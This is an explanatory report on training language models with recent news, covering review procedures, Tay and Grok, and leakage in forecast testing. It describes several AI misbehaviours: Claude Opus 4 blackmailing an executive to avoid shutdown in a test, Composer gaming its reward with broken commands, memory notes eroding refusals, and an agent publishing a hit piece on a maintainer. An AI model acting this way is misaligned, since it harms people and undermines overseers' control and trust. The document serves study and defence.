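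OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. All three then had reasoning training, which rewards correct answers in mathematics, coding and similar tasks. OpenAI left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the documents' effect.

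On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on documents about AI mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On tasks such as coding problems that the copies could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. On some tests, the copy trained on examples of misbehaving AI behaved better than the one trained on good examples.

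OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make misbehavior more salient to a model, which would help it learn good behavior later. This is a guess, and OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. Still, the experiments are the best evidence against worrying about ordinary AI news. If hundreds of thousands of documents about treacherous AI didn't consistently change a model's actions, a few thousand news reports probably wouldn't either.

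### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

In one of Anthropic's tests of its own models, an AI working for a fictional company reads in the office email that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* says the behavior came mainly from the original training, and that later training did not discourage it enough.

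*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a technical explanation of the failure. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tool use. When the test put the model in charge of an email account, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued as an AI in such a story would. The researchers think the model "most likely" learned what to expect of an AI from science fiction.

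In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good conduct was partly tied to the character called Claude. Training on invented stories about admirable AIs reduced misbehavior, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In one experiment, training on a large set of these stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic sets for Claude, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

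Neither result proves that science fiction caused the blackmail, since a remedy can work without undoing the cause. To test this, Anthropic would need to train a model without the fiction and compare it with one trained with it. Tice and colleagues' filtered model comes closest, but its blocklist removed news and research as well as novels.

Tice and colleagues rewrote public-domain books to include good AI characters, such as a cheerful and loyal AI companion for Huckleberry Finn, but found the rewritten books far less effective than documents about specific dilemmas. Anthropic's stories spelled out the AI's reasons for acting as it did, which may be why they worked better.

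Anthropic and OpenAI also disagree about whether such effects last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains persisted through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But they rewarded harmlessness, while OpenAI rewarded correct answers. Both results could be right if later training preserves good behavior only when it also exercises that behavior.

Later training can also remove most of the misbehavior without changing what the model reads about AI. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Its rate of misbehavior across three such tests fell from 22% to about 1%. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation, but warns that its tests can't rule out other harmful actions.

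### What a model loses without news about AI

A user might ask Claude whether an earlier version ever threatened anyone. Opus 4 often did so in a fictional test, and Anthropic then changed its training. A model without news about AI could only say that it doesn't know, or wrongly deny it. It also couldn't name a known security flaw in its own product or explain why its maker had withdrawn the product. Claude, for example, knew about Fable 5's suspension only from a notice.

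General tests wouldn't reveal this ignorance. Tice and colleagues' filtered model averaged 48% on seven tests of knowledge and skills, and the ordinary model averaged 49%, but those tests weren't designed to measure what a model knows about AI companies or their products. The filter would also remove a lot of harmless material, since it flagged nearly a tenth of the web text.

A model that has learned nothing about itself in training must search when someone asks about it, and it may find false information, as Grok did when asked its surname. Filtering the training data can therefore replace a small risk to the model's behavior with a larger risk of false answers. Developers can make false answers less likely by adding notices to the system prompt, but they would be choosing which of their own faults to mention.

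There is a better case for withholding only the details that could help a model recognize when it is being monitored or tested. Tice and colleagues point out that detailed writing about how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when someone is watching. Published tests raise a similar problem. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose original training predated Anthropic's report on blackmail, so that the models couldn't know the scenario. A newer model may have been trained on dozens of articles about it, and could behave well because it recognizes the test. A developer could leave the test's full script out of the training data and keep the news that Opus 4 failed it.

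For the rest of the news, a developer can add details that many reports leave out: which model was involved, whether the events were real or part of a test, and what the company changed afterwards. These details help the model answer users more accurately and make it less likely to treat one system's failure as a description of every AI.

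## What can go wrong when a deployed system learns from current material without review?

A deployed system that learns from current material without review can pick up false reports, abuse from groups of users, or bad habits and carry them into later conversations. Its safety behavior can also weaken even when everything it learned was harmless. The people who run it may not be able to work out what caused the change.

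Review means that a person or a test checks new material before it can cause a lasting change in the system's weights, stored memory or standing instructions.

Microsoft's Tay probably produced hateful posts partly because it learned from social media. People often cite xAI's Grok as another example, but xAI's account is that such learning played no part in Grok's case.

### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated the slang of a teenage girl. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers had trained it on anonymized public data and lines by professional comedians, and expected it to learn more language from users. A few hours after the release, someone posted a link to Tay on the message board 4chan and urged users to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic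 messages. Within 16 hours Tay had posted more than 95,000 tweets, and so many were abusive that Microsoft suspended the account.

Some of the abuse involved no learning, because Tay had a "repeat after me" function that let users dictate tweets word for word. Other tweets were not dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum treats this as language Tay had absorbed from the trolls. Microsoft also pointed to learning in its first statement, which Ingram (2016) quoted in Fortune: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate."

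That explanation is likely but unproven. The Gervais reply could also have come from the public data in Tay's original training, and the published accounts don't explain how Tay stored what users told it. Tay's instructions seem to have mattered less, apart from those that gave it a teenage persona. Microsoft had prepared stock answers for a few sensitive subjects, but it apparently didn't check what Tay learned from one user before Tay used it with another. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologized and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. Even a one-day delay before Tay reused new phrases would probably have given staff time to notice the attack.

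### Grok on 8 July 2025

Grok answers posts on X when users tag it. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code outside the language model had added old instructions that xAI no longer used. The update went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, and the instructions stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot.

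xAI ran experiments to find out which of the instructions were to blame, and named three:

- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply like a human and be engaging, without repeating what the post already said.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritize engaging the user over its core values and to follow earlier posts in a thread even when they were hateful.

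By xAI's account, the update was independent of the underlying language model, so the weights stayed the same and the model learned nothing from the extremist posts. Grok read them as context for a single reply, as it does with any thread. The lasting change that escaped review was in the instructions, which made Grok copy what it read.

This may not be the whole explanation. Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, and imitating a thread can't explain hate that the thread didn't contain. The historian Angus Johnston called xAI's account "easily falsified" in a TechCrunch report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), a PolitiFact article, reports that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are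 politically incorrect". That change may have contributed, or the model's weights may already have made such replies likely.

xAI had promised stricter review two months earlier. After Grok engaged in Holocaust denial in May, the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said it would make sure nobody could change Grok's prompts without review. In the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), US lawmakers asked which checks it had actually introduced. A review of the prompt file alone would miss a piece of code that adds lines to the prompt afterwards, so someone has to check the full text that reaches the model. Deleting the instructions also didn't remove the posts' effects, because a week later Grok 4 found the "MechaHitler" meme when it searched for its own surname.

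### Stored memory

Tay and Grok went wrong within hours and in public. A system with stored memory can change more gradually, and without anyone intending harm.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent worked through a set of software problems for three rounds and summarized its strategies in notes. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without the notes in its context. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the other quarter of cases with the notes, the agent neither refused nor produced working harmful code. The notes were about fixing software, and nobody had planted anything in them. A context full of completed tasks may make a model more likely to complete the next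 one.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 case histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance in which a particular action had earned good feedback. In one service case, refunds had earned good ratings, and the agent began offering refunds nobody had asked for. In a medical case, an agent that had been praised for reassurance told a user with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, put the action that had earned good feedback ahead of the user's or the company's interests in more than 60% of cases. The researchers designed the histories to tempt the models, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower.

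Irrelevant notes can also affect how a model uses its tools. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared the settings that models chose for the same tool call when they had no stored memories, neutral memories or biased memories. Neutral memories changed few settings, but biased ones changed many in every model, even when they were a small fraction of what the system retrieved. Each memory stated the personal situation it came from, so the models had enough information to tell that it didn't apply. Similarly, a note that a user distrusts one newspaper might lead a system to exclude it from searches on unrelated subjects.

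A system's notes can become less accurate even when it reads nothing new. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a system which repeatedly summarizes its notes loses some detail each time, so the notes drift from the original record. In Norland, a note might begin as "An opposition paper says the interior minister may resign over Vell", become "The interior minister is expected to resign", and end as "The interior minister is resigning". Keeping the original article and writing each new summary from it would prevent this.

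Such changes can be difficult to undo. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave an agent a description of itself as careful, then replaced it with one that called for decisive answers. The agent built up notes from users who preferred speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but left the notes in place. A second model scored how decisive the agent's answers were on five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment.

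| Description in use | Notes from users | Decisiveness score |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | None | 2.0 |
| Decisive | None | 7.0 |
| Decisive | Kept | 7.0 |
| Careful, restored | Kept | 5.4 |

About two-thirds of the change remained ((5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68). The experiment was small and used one family of models. The notes also included what users had asked for, so the agent may have kept answering briskly because it was following those requests. To separate the two effects, Tallam would need to test the same users with an agent that had the careful description throughout. Either way, a developer who wants the old behavior back has to restore the old notes as well as the old instructions.

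### Drift over long sessions

Geng and colleagues found that a model's opinions can shift as it reads. Its manner can also shift as it works. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested models at 12 points along a coding session of 9,643 steps. It covered 23 models from ten organizations. Many drifted from their usual assistant character, mainly in tone and in how they described themselves. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly changed. Replacing the older part of the context with a summary, which long-running systems do to save space, didn't reliably restore the original character.

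An important limitation of these tests is that the models were continuing a transcript produced by a different model. *ContextEcho* notes that nobody has yet tested how far all 23 models would drift over their own work. A change in tone also doesn't necessarily mean a change in safety or accuracy.

*Agent Drift* (2026) reports results from a simulation of 847 workflows, in which drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions and 53.2% of financial analysis systems drifted within 500. These figures are less alarming than they sound, because they follow from the simulation's assumptions and were not measured in deployed systems.

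### Systems that retrain themselves

At least one company, the code-editor maker Cursor, already updates a model's weights from live use several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. The system collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the Composer model and turns their reactions, such as whether they keep an edit, into rewards. It then adjusts the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the new version if the results haven't worsened. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison with the previous version, users kept 2.28% more of the edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

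The company also describes two unwanted habits. Its software originally discarded any example with an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues caught the second habit by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the rewards. They argue that such tricks are easier to spot with real users than with simulated ones.

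That is a reasonable argument for code, because a program that doesn't work soon annoys the person who needs it. It's much weaker for political news, where users may prefer a false answer to a true one. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a way of training on users' follow-up messages and warns that the method alone can't distinguish helpful feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. If 10,000 members of a campaign complained whenever an assistant mentioned a court ruling, the training signal would look like 10,000 corrections. 4chan users manipulated Tay in a similar way with far less effort.

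Self-training can weaken safety even without hostile users. Shao and colleagues examined models that had learned by generating and solving their own coding problems, and found that every one was less safe afterwards. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten, safety declined gradually. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats this decline as a general property of further training, because even harmless examples can move the weights in a direction that undoes earlier safety training.

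### Why an old safety test doesn't cover a new version

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that testing only a model's answers can't establish how the model will behave after an update, because different weights can produce identical answers and still respond very differently to training.

In a simple example, a model has two weights and outputs w₂ · w₁ · x for an input x. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same output for every input as weights of 10 and 0.1, so no test question can distinguish the two models. If both models then take one training step that lowers the output, with an input of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, each weight falls by 0.01 times the other weight.

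| Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 9.999 and 0 | 0 |

Large models have billions of weights, so they have far more room for such differences. Bakman and colleagues trained language models to pass tests of privacy, honesty and resistance to harmful requests, but fail them after one more training step on harmless data. Larger models could contain more of this hidden behavior.

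The researchers built these models to fail, so the result doesn't show that ordinary updates have the same effect. It does show that a developer can't rely on a test of the March version to approve the April one. The developer can still test the April version itself, but only if there is a pause between training and release.

### The case for learning without review

Speed is the most obvious argument for learning without review, but it applies mainly to systems that can't search and to stored notes that a system needs the same day. If a court moves a voter registration deadline two days before it falls, a correction that spends a week in review arrives too late, and during a flood or an evacuation even an hour matters. But a search or a notice in the system prompt can supply the new deadline at once, without changing the weights.

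Review also costs money. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) points out that re-running a model's entire alignment training whenever a regulation or social norm changes is impractical, which is a reason to use smaller, quicker checks for small changes. Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that automated tests needn't take long, although tests for broken code won't detect a political slant.

The third argument is that review gives a central editor the power to decide which accounts of the world count, while a system that learned directly from millions of people would have no such editor. In practice, though, the most active and best organized users would have the most influence, and nobody would have chosen them or be able to hold them to account. The worry about central editors is still serious, and adding a review procedure doesn't answer it.

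### The case against

Errors that enter the weights or the notes persist after the source corrects them, and small changes add up. Suppose each weekly update lowers the share of harmful requests a model refuses by half a percentage point, starting from 90%. A test with 1,000 requests has a margin of error of about two points, so it can't reliably detect one week's drop. After 26 weeks, the rate has fallen by 13 points. A developer who compares each version only with the one before may never notice, so the comparison should also include the original model.

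Causes are hard to trace once many small changes have accumulated. In early 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, after the project rejected its code. Shambaugh describes the case in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). The agent's anonymous operator came forward in February and called it a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator had rotated between several models, all running on OpenClaw, a program for autonomous agents.

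By then, the agent's instruction files contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The operator could not say which model had added or changed some of the lines, but assumed they had gradually changed after the agent joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One commenter on Hacker News suspected that this was an excuse. A dated log of every change to the files would have shown whether the lines changed after the agent joined Moltbook.

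### A review procedure

A developer who wants a model to learn from recent news can reduce these risks by working through seven steps.

1. Choose the sources before looking at the stories. The list should include official records and outlets with different political leanings, with a limit on how much any one of them contributes.
2. Hold back breaking reports until they settle. A reasonable rule is to wait for an official record, or for four weeks without a significant correction. Search can cover the story in the meantime.
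3. Separate dated facts from opinion. "Parliament passed the bill on 3 May" can go in as a fact. "The bill is a disgrace" should go in only with the name of the person who said it, or not at all.
4. Update a copy of the model, mixing in older text to limit forgetting. The version that people are using stays as it is.
5. Run the same factual, political and safety tests on the old version and the copy, with search switched off so that the answers show what training changed. Set the pass marks beforehand, and include the original release in the comparison.
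6. Release the copy in stages, starting with a small share of users, and stop if complaints or errors rise.
7. Keep the old version together with its instructions and stored notes, so that a return to it restores the whole system.

Stored notes need a lighter form of the same procedure, because a system may write hundreds a day. Each note can list its source, date and expiry date. A person then has to approve only the notes that would change how the system behaves, such as a new instruction the system has written for itself.

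These steps would still miss some problems, because a test covers only the questions someone thought to ask, and a slant shared by all the chosen sources will look like neutrality. Someone other than the person who chose the sources should therefore approve the release.

### An assistant returning after six months

Suppose Norland's public libraries switch off their AI assistant on 1 April and want to restart it on 1 October. In the meantime, the government reopens the Vell crossing, a June election brings in a new prime minister, and the newspapers argue all summer about whether closing the crossing was justified. On 26 September, one paper reports that the new finance minister is about to resign.

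The libraries can bring the assistant back on 1 October, before they finish the review, by using the old model with search switched on and a notice giving the dates of the gap. They should first check its stored notes, because one from March, "The election is in June", is now misleading. They can then continue the review on a copy.

| Material from the gap | What the reviewers do with it |
|---|---|
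| Certified election result | Train on it, with the date |
| Reopening of the Vell crossing on 2 May | Train on it, with the date |
| Summer's editorials about the closure | Include articles from each side, naming who argued what |
| Report that the finance minister will resign | Hold it back and leave it to search |
| Library opening hours | Leave them to search, since they change often |

After training the copy, the libraries run the tests. The numbers here are invented.

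| Test, with search off | Old version | First copy | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about April to September | 11% | 84% | At least 75% |
| Correct answers about earlier events | 91% | 90% | At most 2 points lower |
| Political questions whose answer changes sides when the wording does | 6% | 15% | At most 8% |
| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 98% | At most 1 point lower |

The copy has learned the news and kept its earlier knowledge and safety behavior, but it fails the political test. The reviewers find that 70% of the training articles about Vell came from the newspaper that supported the closure, because it published more of them. They limit each paper to 30%, fill the difference with parliamentary records and agency reports, and train a new copy from the old version. The new copy scores 7% on the political test and passes the others.

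In mid-November the libraries give the new version to one branch, a week later to ten, and then to all of them. By then the finance minister has denied the 26 September report and is still in office. If the libraries had put the first copy straight into service with that report in its training text, borrowers might have heard for months that she had resigned.

### Who picks the sources

The libraries' reviewers made several political decisions, including which newspapers to admit and what counts as changing sides. A government that controls those decisions can use the same procedure to shape the AI's answers.

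President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It sets two principles for language models that US federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it should be nonpartisan and should not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order counts concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias as part of DEI.

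In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as usage policies and model descriptions. Agencies must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Under the order, a vendor whose contract is ended for non-compliance may have to pay for removing its system.

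There is a fair case for these rules. A customer may set conditions for what it buys, few people would object to the truth-seeking principle, the required documents could also help outsiders, and the order does not cover products for the public. But it requires neutrality while calling one political side's ideas dogma. A developer updating a model for a federal contract therefore has a financial reason to leave out articles about systemic racism, even ones that accurately report a court ruling or a study. If the company sells the same model to everyone, the public gets that version too.

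China's rules apply much more widely. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. A technical document from 2024, which became the basis of a national standard in 2025, sets numerical limits. Developers must sample each source of training text and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful, a definition that includes political content. They also need at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, with a refusal rate of at least 95%, and at least 500 that it should normally answer. They must assess the model again after an important update.

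China's process is technically close to the procedure above, with vetted sources, fixed pass marks and a new test for each version. It becomes political control because the state defines the wrong answers and a company that disagrees can't legally offer its model to the Chinese public. An American developer can refuse a federal contract and stay in business, although losing such a large customer is a considerable penalty.

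Rules about how a source works are harder to abuse than rules about its conclusions. A developer can require outlets on every side to date their articles, name their authors and publish corrections. It can also have people with opposing views write the political test questions, and publish those questions along with the list of sources and the reasons for each exclusion. If Norland's interior ministry then persuaded the libraries to drop the newspaper that opposed the closure, readers would see that the newspaper was missing from the list, and could compare the old and new versions' answers about Vell.

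## When is it better to leave the gap unfilled?

A developer should leave a model uninformed when someone needs to know what it would say without the news. Researchers need this when they test a model's forecasts on past events, use a model to judge unfamiliar claims, build one to represent an earlier period, or study a retired model as it was. An ordinary assistant needs the news because people ask it about current matters, such as tomorrow's deadline.

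### Forecasts about the past

Researchers can test whether a model predicts elections by asking about upcoming ones and waiting for the results. Often they backtest instead, asking about past elections and telling the model to answer as of an earlier date. This gives them a score the same day, but the score measures forecasting only if the model doesn't use what it learned about the results. Using that knowledge is called leakage.

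Suppose a model remembers the outcome of a share m of the test events and correctly predicts a share a of the rest. Its score is then:

score = m + (1 − m) · a

A model that recalls none of the outcomes but correctly predicts 76% of them gets the same score as one that recalls half and correctly predicts 52% of the rest, barely better than a coin toss (0.5 + 0.5 × 52% = 76%). Only the first would be much use for predicting next year's elections.

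*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of describing Twitter as of 1 May 2015. A person could describe a service for 140-character messages run by Dick Costolo and leave out Elon Musk's purchase of it in 2022 and its new name, X. Leading models mention Musk and X even when the prompt clearly states the date.

For a question with a single answer, the researchers count a leak whenever the model gives an outcome that became known only after the stated date. For longer texts, they split the answer into n claims and calculate the share that came too late:

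L = (1/n) · Σ lᵢ

Here lᵢ is 1 if claim i became verifiable only after the date, and 0 otherwise. A ten-claim description of Twitter in 2015 that mentions both Musk's purchase and the new name has a leakage rate of 20%. The table shows the rates for three leading models of early 2026.

| Model | Questions dated 1 day before the event | 14 days before | 30 days before | Claims in encyclopedia-style texts |
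|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% | 15.8% |

Ding and colleagues attribute the high leak rates one day before an event to a weak sense of exact dates. But they count every correct answer as a leak, and a well-informed person can often predict an outcome the day before, so some of those answers may be forecasts. Forecasting is a less convincing explanation for Gemini, whose rate hardly falls when the date is a month earlier.

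### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The wording and placement of the instruction affect how much leaks. Ding and colleagues found less leakage with "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" than with "Assume today is May 1, 2009". Putting the instruction before the question also worked better than putting it after. These differences suggest that models don't reliably check each fact against the date.

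They then trained two small Qwen models to make that check. GPT-5.4 wrote critiques of possible answers that pointed out any claims that came too late, explained why, and ended with a verdict. The Qwen models learned to write such critiques, and afterwards answered new questions directly. In the smaller model, leakage fell from 76.75% to 0.75% on single-answer questions and from 21.8% to 14.0% in longer texts. When the critiques checked only whether claims were true, leakage in the longer texts was almost unchanged, at 22.0%, because a true claim can still be too late, as Musk's purchase of Twitter is for 2015.

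The main results report only leakage for these questions, so the 0.75% doesn't show whether the model had become a useful forecaster or just a cautious one. A model that declines every question has no leakage, while a good forecaster should name the true outcome fairly often. For the longer texts, the researchers also measured accuracy, which rose from 61.7% to 66.2%, but about one claim in seven still came from after the date.

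A model that searches the web can find the outcome even if it doesn't remember it. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) warns that date filters rely on unreliable information about when a page appeared, so later material gets through. It proposes splitting the model's reasoning into separate claims and admitting only those verified as old enough. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a subtler case in which a date-restricted search returned an article about the mechanics of the Electoral College. The article was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

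The choice of questions can also reveal outcomes. Suppose a company closes at the end of 2024. Earlier that year, forecasters could have asked many questions about its 2025 results, but someone who later writes questions from 2025 news will find few articles about it. A test made from news articles, such as Daily Oracle, may therefore contain too many surviving companies, and a model that always predicts survival will score too well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends keeping only questions for which the tester could have verified every possible outcome.

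The surest way to keep a model from remembering outcomes it is asked to forecast is to use one that never read about them. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes ChronoGPT, a family of models with a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by its date. But Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, note that the largest models in such yearly families have 4 billion parameters, so a forecasting score for one of them is weak evidence of how well GPT-6 Astra forecasts.

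The safest events for testing a leading model are those since its own effective cutoff. If the developer trains the model on them, researchers have to wait for new ones.

### A judge that hasn't heard the news

People often come across a false claim before anyone has checked it. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, asked whether it helps to know the persuasion strategies common in false claims, such as appeals to fear or borrowed authority. To test this on a language model, they needed events that weren't in its training data, because its verdicts might otherwise have reflected what it had learned about them.

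They chose GPT-4o-mini, whose training data ends in October 2023, and 20 later events or running news stories. For each, they asked the model when it happened, whether the model had reliable knowledge of it, and which facts the model could recall. They excluded 12 because the model reported having reliable knowledge of them from before its cutoff. Many of these were recurring subjects, such as climate change and COVID-19. The eight they kept included the Paris Olympics and the collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore.

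A model can lack information about an event and still have enough general knowledge to reject a claim about it. GPT-4o generated 800 false claims about the eight events. According to GPT-4o-mini's responses, it had no factual basis for judging 398 of them but could judge another 370 from general knowledge. For example, a model needs no information about the 2024 meeting in Davos to reject a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips in people.

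The researchers then had the model answer as various simulated US adults and rate the believability of 240 of the false claims and 40 true ones, from 1 to 7. Before some of the ratings, they briefed it on persuasion strategies and reminded it that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false. The table shows how much higher the model rated true claims than false ones, on average.

| False claims used in the comparison | Without the briefing | With the briefing |
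|---|---|---|
| Model reported no factual basis | 0.28 points | 1.66 points |
| Model reported general knowledge | 1.27 points | 2.46 points |

Without the briefing, the model could hardly tell true claims from false ones that it had no basis for judging. An experiment that used only those false claims would have made the model look much better at judging new information than it was.

Selecting events by the model's own reports of its knowledge is a weakness. Two of the eight subjects were election fraud allegations around the world and cases of murder and violent crime, and the training data of a model trained up to 2023 must have included a great deal about both. The study of financial backtesting described earlier found that several models' reports overstated what they had learned. That error would only make researchers discard usable events, but if a model's reports understated what it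 had learned, researchers would keep events it already had information about, which would spoil the test. Quizzing the model on each event and comparing its scores with guessing would be a more reliable check.

An uninformed model also isn't necessarily a good substitute for an uninformed person. The briefing widened the model's overall gap between true and false claims by 1.29 points. Among the 749 US adults Guo and colleagues tested, the briefing widened the gap by 0.23 points, which wasn't statistically significant. For claims on subjects people found unfamiliar, the increase was 0.42 points.

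The model made each rating in a separate call with no memory of the others, so a true claim it had read in one call couldn't help it in the next. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4o-mini on news from 2024, separate calls wouldn't have stopped the model from using that knowledge, and the researchers would have needed other events or another model.

### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

Some researchers build models that lack all recent knowledge. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a "vintage" model, meaning one trained only on historical text. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (Willison, 2026). Luo and colleagues' TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913.

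Asking a modern model to play a character from 1913 would be much cheaper, but the model would still have modern knowledge. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, cites research arguing that neither prompts nor fine-tuning removes anachronisms.

Choosing old books isn't enough to keep later text out. Luo and colleagues took precautions at several stages:

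- They removed library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses that archives had added to the scanned books.
- They built the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads and writes, from the historical texts. A standard one would have included modern vocabulary.
- They taught the model to answer questions using text from before 1913. A program rejected any answer with a word that wasn't in its source document, apart from common words such as "the". Claude Opus wrote the first thousand questions to fit these answers, and people checked them for later knowledge.

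Some later text still got in because the filter used a single date for each source. For a journal, that could be the year the series began, so volumes from long after 1913 passed. Luo and colleagues traced two of the model's answers to such volumes, one about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They also report that Talkie could name the US president in 1936.

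They tested the models on 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. The more accurate of TypewriterLM's two question-answering versions gave the right year and correct further details for 6.2% of events before its cutoff and 0.1% of later ones. Talkie's figures were 34.5% and 0.0%. TypewriterLM's leakage is low partly because the model recalls little of anything. If it recalled leaked events as often as events before its cutoff, its training data would include text about nearly 2% of the later events (0.1% divided by 6.2%). This estimate is crude because the 0.1% is a single event.

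Luo and colleagues also measured how improbable a description of each event was under each model. Under the historical models, improbability rose for events from around the models' cutoffs onward, while a modern model showed no such rise. A historian could use this measure to look for events that earlier writing had made easier to imagine. A low score would need checking, though, because a description can also score low when its wording is familiar.

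Asking TypewriterLM about smartphones or a current election can show which words and assumptions from its training books it applies to the subject. Its answers aren't evidence of what is true now, and they are weak evidence of what people in 1913 would have thought. Books from Harvard Library, weighted toward US publications, make up 97.7% of the training text, and Luo and colleagues say the model reflects "one possible 1913 worldview". Comparing models helps a little. The Ranke-4B family has cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, so a researcher can ask an early and a late version the same question and see how the text from the years between changed the answer.

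A model without recent knowledge also lets researchers introduce the news deliberately. Luo and colleagues suggest putting "future" events in a historical model's context to see how it reacts. If the model had already trained on those events, researchers couldn't tell whether its response was a first reaction or something it had learned in training.

### Claude Opus 3 in retirement

A retired model offers a similar opportunity over years instead of a century. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use it on claude.ai, and others can request API access. Anthropic also interviewed the model before retiring it. Its answers expressed an interest in sharing "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users. Anthropic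 suggested a blog, the model agreed, and the company set up a newsletter, Claude's Corner, with weekly essays for at least three months.

Anthropic's staff review each essay and post it by hand, but they don't edit it. The company says it will have a high bar for vetoing anything and that the model doesn't speak for Anthropic. It planned to try different prompts and contexts, including very short prompts, earlier essays, and news or updates from the company. The announcement doesn't commit Anthropic to using news in any particular essay. The company expected the model to write about AI safety, philosophy and its own retirement, with occasional poetry.

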